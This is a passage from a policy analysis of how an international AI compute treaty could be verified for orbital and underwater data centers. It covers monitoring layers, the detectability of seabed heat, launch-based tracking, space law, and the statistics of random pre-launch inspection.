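| Chip security features | The chip keeps a record of its activity for confidential analysis | Needs no visit, if inspectors trusted the chip before launch |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Someone has to install them before launch |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Someone has to install them before launch, but outsiders could compare the readings with radiator heat |
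| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depend on staff on the ground |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Depend on staff on the ground |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on possible violators | Can include launch monitoring and satellite tracking |

Orbit could make the two layers that use attached devices more secure. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems, because the owner of a data center on the ground can reach the monitoring devices at any time. The owner of a satellite cannot open it after launch without sending another spacecraft, which trackers might notice. The owner could still attack the device through software. Radiation could also break it, and a verifier would have trouble telling radiation damage from sabotage.

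All six layers need more than a written treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that people could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, but that programs that rely on personnel could start sooner.

### What a study of underwater data centers found

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the closest detailed study of a hidden data center in an unusual place. It examines whether a state could secretly train a large AI model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. It estimates that this would take 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 sealed two-megawatt pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

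The heat would be hard to detect, because moving water carries it away. A current flowing past the pods warms by about:

ΔT = P / (c v w h)

P is the waste heat, c is the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and h is the depth of water that mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters a second keeps the warming to about 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. In calm water a similar estimate gives 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so an owner would avoid sheltered bays and lakes.

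Underwater microphones might work slightly better. Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues think a sensor could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, and the sensor would probably have to be inside another country's territorial waters.

Construction would be much easier to notice. The pods need strong pressure hulls, which perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables a large cluster would need. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and follow the ships. Repairs would attract attention too. Meta's Llama 3 training run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, counting every cause. At the same rate per chip, a run with 100,000 chips would be interrupted every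 half hour.

Launches play a similar role for orbit. At Forethought's 41 kilograms per kilowatt, 150 to 200 megawatts of computing would weigh 6,200 to 8,200 tonnes and take 41 to 55 fully loaded Starship flights. If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take another 8 to 11 flights a year.

| | Seabed | Low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from a running facility | Usually lost in the current | Easy to detect, but hard to tie to computing |
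| Easiest stage to notice | Building hulls and laying cables | Launch |
| What observers would watch | 20–30 shipyards and about 60 cable ships | A few launch sites |
| Repairs | Ships have to raise the pods | The owner launches replacements |
| Foreign sensors nearby | Need permission in territorial waters | Can pass freely, since no state owns an orbit |

Orbit therefore looks like a worse hiding place than the seabed. Teague and colleagues consider even the seabed a poor choice compared with a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where trucks can deliver the chips and technicians can walk in to fix them.

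Commercial activity also makes orbit harder to judge. Teague and colleagues expect an underwater facility built to evade a treaty to look quite different from a commercial one, because training a large model underwater makes little economic sense. In orbit, companies are already planning satellite fleets large enough for such training, so a violator might only need to hide what some of its satellites were doing.

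### Is new law necessary?

Critics of the Starmind decision see a gap in the law. The American Astronomical Society, whose petition the FCC denied, wants the commission to consider infrared astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could do so. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* also quotes the Secure World Foundation, which told the FCC that constellations like Starmind raise new technical, environmental and governance questions. The FCC considers effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction, so it is unlikely to examine a satellite's computing.

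The opposing argument is that a government would keep legal authority over its companies' computers in space, because the Outer Space Treaty makes it responsible for their activities there. The United States must authorize and supervise SpaceX's satellites, and it keeps jurisdiction over those it registers. If Congress required companies to report large AI training runs, it could apply that requirement in orbit as well as in Texas.

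The second argument is convincing about a government's power over its own companies. In August 2025 a presidential order told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, which suggests that the American government sees gaps in how it uses that power. But state responsibility does little for a foreign government that distrusts the United States, which knows whom to ask but has no right to a detailed answer or an inspection. State responsibility also does not help when the owner is the state itself.

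An owner might also look for a lenient government. Under the Registration Convention, a country is a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site. So the United States would be a launching state for a foreign data center launched from Florida. But launching states can agree on which of them registers the object. The Outer Space Treaty also does not define which government is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company that operates in several countries.

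### Declaring computers and inspecting them before launch

States could start declaring orbital computers without a new treaty, because the Registration Convention lets them send the UN extra information. A useful declaration would include the satellite's mass, the area of its solar array and radiator, the number and type of its chips, its average and peak power, and the company that controls the computing. Outsiders could check several of these from a distance. They could use launch records to put an upper limit on the mass, the array's area to estimate the most power it could generate, and the radiator's temperature to estimate roughly how much power the satellite is using.

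The rules would have to count chips across whole fleets. If each Starmind satellite carries a 72-chip rack like the one Nvidia is adapting, none would reach a threshold of 1,000 chips per satellite, but 14 satellites together would have about 1,000 chips, and 228 would have as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

The Secure World Foundation (2024) sees a role for voluntary commitments when governments have nobody to negotiate with, since one country can make them quickly. Formal agreements are harder to reach but have legal force. A country that declared its own computers might put pressure on others to do the same, but it would also reveal its computing capacity to rivals that had made no such commitment.

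Chips are hardest to verify from a distance, so inspectors would have to count them before launch, which would require access to the factory or the building where crews load the rocket. The inspectors would weigh the satellite, compare its chips with the declaration, install any monitoring devices and seal it. They would then have to confirm that the sealed satellite was the one that flew.

SpaceX's last license deadlines imply about 685 new satellites a day. Inspectors could not open them all, but they could open a random sample. If 830 satellites in a fleet of 100,000 did not match their declarations, checking 360 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Random checks would work especially well against computers hidden in communications satellites. If an owner hid 10 kilowatts of computing in every satellite in a fleet of 10,000, inspectors would find it in the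 first one they opened. If the owner instead concentrated the same computing in 2,000 of those satellites, using their entire power supply, 14 random checks would probably be enough to find it.

Governments would resist opening some payloads to inspection. The United States keeps the contents of its spy satellites secret, and American export rules restrict what companies can reveal to foreigners about many spacecraft. If an agreement exempted military satellites, a state could put its computers on them. Negotiators might limit the exemption by weight, since a large computing facility would be far heavier than a few spy satellites.

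Satellites already in orbit when an agreement began would not have been inspected before launch, but many would wear out within about five years. Inspectors would also learn little about how the owner later used the chips, because operators can send a satellite new software after launch. States could check a limit on hardware by counting chips at the factory, but to check a limit on what the chips run, they would need records that both sides trusted, either from the chips themselves or from a sealed device beside them.
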